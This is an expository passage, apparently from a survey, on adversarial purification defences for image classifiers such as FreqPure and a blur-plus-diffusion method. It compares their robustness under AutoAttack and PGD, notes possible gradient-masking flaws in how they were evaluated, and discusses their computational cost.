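At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates the clean image. FreqPure takes the Fourier transform of this estimate and replaces its low-frequency amplitudes with those of the attacked image. It also keeps the low-frequency phases within a set range around those of the attacked image. FreqPure separates low from high frequencies with the same mask as an ideal low-pass filter, but it takes the high frequencies entirely from the diffusion model's estimate instead of removing them.

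Pei and colleagues tested each part separately on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Kept from the attacked image | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.8% | 71.7% |
| Low-frequency amplitude | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Low-frequency phase, within a range | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| Both | 92.2% | 77.4% |

Either part adds about 5 points of accuracy under attack. Keeping both does no better than amplitude alone under AutoAttack, but it avoids the loss of clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack was measured on 512 images, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

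PGD with 200 steps, using an approximate gradient through the denoising process, reduced FreqPure's accuracy to 59.4%, compared with 77.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack should normally be at least as strong as PGD, so this 18-point gap suggests that AutoAttack had trouble computing useful gradients. One adversarially trained network of the same design scored 66.0% under PGD and 62.8% under AutoAttack. Under the stronger attack on each system, FreqPure was slightly less robust than this network, although its clean accuracy was higher. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are hard to evaluate because accurate gradients are difficult to compute.

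Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, blur the image with a fixed mean filter, then restore it with a diffusion model trained to turn low-resolution pictures into sharp ones. The filter is meant to weaken the perturbation so that the restoration doesn't reproduce it.

They report that non-square windows work particularly well, as does leaving the centre pixel out of the average. For ImageNet, they average the 14 neighbours in a 3 × 5 pixel window, and for CIFAR-10 they use an ordinary 2 × 2 mean. It isn't obvious why leaving out the centre helps, because a perturbation of 8 levels with random signs shrinks to about 2.1 levels whether the filter averages 14 pixels or all 15.

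On ImageNet images attacked with AutoAttack, the blur filter alone restored accuracy to 55.9%. Converting the attacked images to whole-number pixel values, without the filter, restored it to 38.3%. Almost any change evidently disrupted many of these perturbations, so the 55.9% overstates what the filter removed.

The complete system was 82.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 80.9% accurate under PGD averaged over random draws, both with perturbations of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it was 66.9% accurate under the averaged PGD, while DiffPure was 38.7% accurate in the same comparison.

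These high scores are hard to trust because the attacks used the gradient through the diffusion model but not through the mean filter. Dai and colleagues say their implementation of the filter blocks the gradient, but the exact gradient of a mean filter is simple, and an attacker could rewrite the code to supply it. Rounding the filtered image to whole pixel values also blocks the gradient, but an attacker can use the usual approximation instead. Until someone runs such an attack, it is unclear how much of the advantage over DiffPure would remain.

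### What the learned part costs

In the larger defences, the filter takes almost no time compared with the networks around it. CSR raised CLIP's running time from 3.4 milliseconds to 4.2 for a clean image, but to 26.2 for an attacked one, because the correction requires computing gradients through the encoder. SIGN took 0.16 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 for the median filter.

Diffusion models take far longer to run. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, the diffusion-based DiffPure made a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model take 48 to 58 times as long to answer, while F3 made it take about four times as long. DiffPure scored higher under attack in that test, 61.6 to F3's 52.5. But on a set of questions about clean ImageNet photographs, DiffPure lowered the score from 81.5% to 62.3%, while a moderate setting of F3 lowered it to 74.7%.

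Dai and colleagues report that their system is on average 44 times faster than other diffusion-based defences. It purifies an image in only 15 denoising steps, without computing gradients. But each step runs a neural network, whereas the mean filter applied beforehand needs only about 14 additions and one division per pixel value.

Diffusion defences are also harder to test because they require so much computation. Pei and colleagues' PGD attack takes 200 steps and averages each gradient over 20 random draws, so attacking one image requires 4,000 gradient computations through the purifier. This is why they used 512 test images instead of the full set of 10,000. An attack through a blur takes hardly more computation than an attack on the classifier alone, so researchers can test a fixed filter much more thoroughly.
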